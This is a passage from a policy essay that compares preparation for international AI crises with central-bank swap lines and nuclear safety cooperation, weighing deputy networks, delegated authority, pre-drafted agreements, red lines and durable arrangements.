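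This matters more for AI because some of the countries best able to build dangerous models are rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected those calls in October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

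Nuclear safety is probably a better guide to dealing with rivals than the swap lines, which are more useful as a guide to what the United States and its allies might do for one another. Chatham House credits the cooperation that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gave governments a place to negotiate. Governments had reason to cooperate even if they weren't friends, because fallout crosses borders.

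### Contact among deputies

Neither Kohn nor Tucker headed his central bank when they talked in South Africa, and staff below them designed the auctions and the swap lines. Governments preparing for an AI crisis could likewise introduce to one another the people who would do the work, such as the heads of testing at AI institutes, the technical directors of cybersecurity agencies and the security chiefs of AI companies. These people would know which details matter, and many of them would stay in their jobs when ministers changed.

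One argument against relying on such contacts is that they can spread distrust as well as confidence. When central bankers consulted one another about Iceland in 2008, they became more sceptical. Close circles also leave people out. India's governor felt excluded from the rich countries' dinners in Basel, and India is not in the network of AI institutes either. Technical staff may not stay long, since the British institute pays less than the private sector. And if Sahasrabuddhe is right about security, officials will not share a secret that could help an enemy, even when they are on warm terms with the person asking.

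Still, meetings are easy to arrange, and officials can invite more countries. A deputy who has already met a counterpart can at least judge whether that person understands the problem and has the authority to act on it.

### Authority delegated beforehand

The authority that the FOMC granted on 16 September 2008 is a useful precedent because it was narrow. It specified who could act, covered a single tool and expired the following January. A government could similarly authorize a few officials to share classified findings with listed allies, or to order a developer to withhold a model for 30 days, and require those officials to report to the legislature afterwards.

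A mistaken order to withhold an AI model would do more harm than a mistaken swap. The Fed expected to get its dollars back, but an order to withhold a model could cost its developer a great deal and deprive defenders of a tool for finding flaws. Officials may also use the power to act quickly against allies. The White House needed no international agreement to interrupt Britain's access in September 2026, and more delegated authority would have made that easier. A delegation of authority could reduce this danger by covering help to allies as explicitly as restrictions.

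Sahasrabuddhe worries that unelected officials improvise in a crisis without political approval. Allen thinks she worries too much, because wide consultation usually conflicts with effectiveness and the real choice is "between improvisation and inaction". Delegating authority in advance partly addresses both concerns, since elected politicians can debate the limits before a crisis and officials can then act without another debate.

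### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House recommends that international organisations prepare tools they can use without waiting for a new treaty, and that governments agree before a crisis on how they will coordinate. A short agreement could specify whom to call, how soon a government must warn its allies, what they may do with the information and who will speak to the public. Officials could test it in exercises like those the G7 is planning.

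Allen objects that no crisis is exactly like the ones before it. He also thinks some crises are too big for the help that governments have promised in advance, so central banks need room to go beyond fixed rules. Similarly, an agreement about flaws in cryptography might not help much after someone steals an AI model.

The 2001 swap contract was written to deal with damaged telephone lines and payment systems, but the Fed and the ECB could reuse most of its rules in a banking panic six years later because those rules covered how to carry out a swap, whatever the reason for it. An AI agreement would probably last longer if it set out how to issue warnings and run shared tests, whatever the reason for them, and left the choice of response to the officials in charge.

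Chatham House also suggests agreeing on "red lines", levels or types of AI risk that governments consider unacceptable. Red lines could help officials act before they have had time to argue, but they could also force a response to a false alarm, and a developer might feel free to take any risk that falls just short of them. The swap lines had no automatic trigger. The Fed and the ECB had the 2001 contract on file in August 2007, but that did not make them act, and a drafted AI agreement could go unused in the same way.

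Another concern is moral hazard, since developers might take greater risks if they expected governments to contain the damage. In 2008 the ECB, not the Fed, bore the risk that a European bank would not repay its dollars. An AI agreement could likewise leave the costs with the developer, though a company may be unable to pay for damage in many countries.

### Arrangements that survive changes of staff

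The Fed's standing swap lines worked in 2020 even though almost all the leaders were new. Britain's access to unreleased AI models has no such protection against changes in leadership, because it rests on voluntary cooperation. Parliament could pass a law requiring companies to give the institute access, but it could not stop the US government from telling American companies to refuse. The two governments could probably protect the institute's access better with an agreement that named the institutions and set a notice period for ending access.

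Even that would last only as long as the United States wanted it to, as with the Fed's standing lines. Permanent arrangements can also preserve old choices about membership. In 2020 the Fed had swap lines with the same fourteen partners as in 2008, again leaving out India. An AI agreement that listed today's ten network members could likewise leave out a country that later became important.

Allen doubts that a new international institution would help in a financial crisis, because it would probably need its members' approval and be as slow as the IMF. The same objection applies to an AI body that had to vote before acting. It is weaker against the body that the 420 scientists propose, because a register of escaped models would need prompt reports from developers but no vote on each case.
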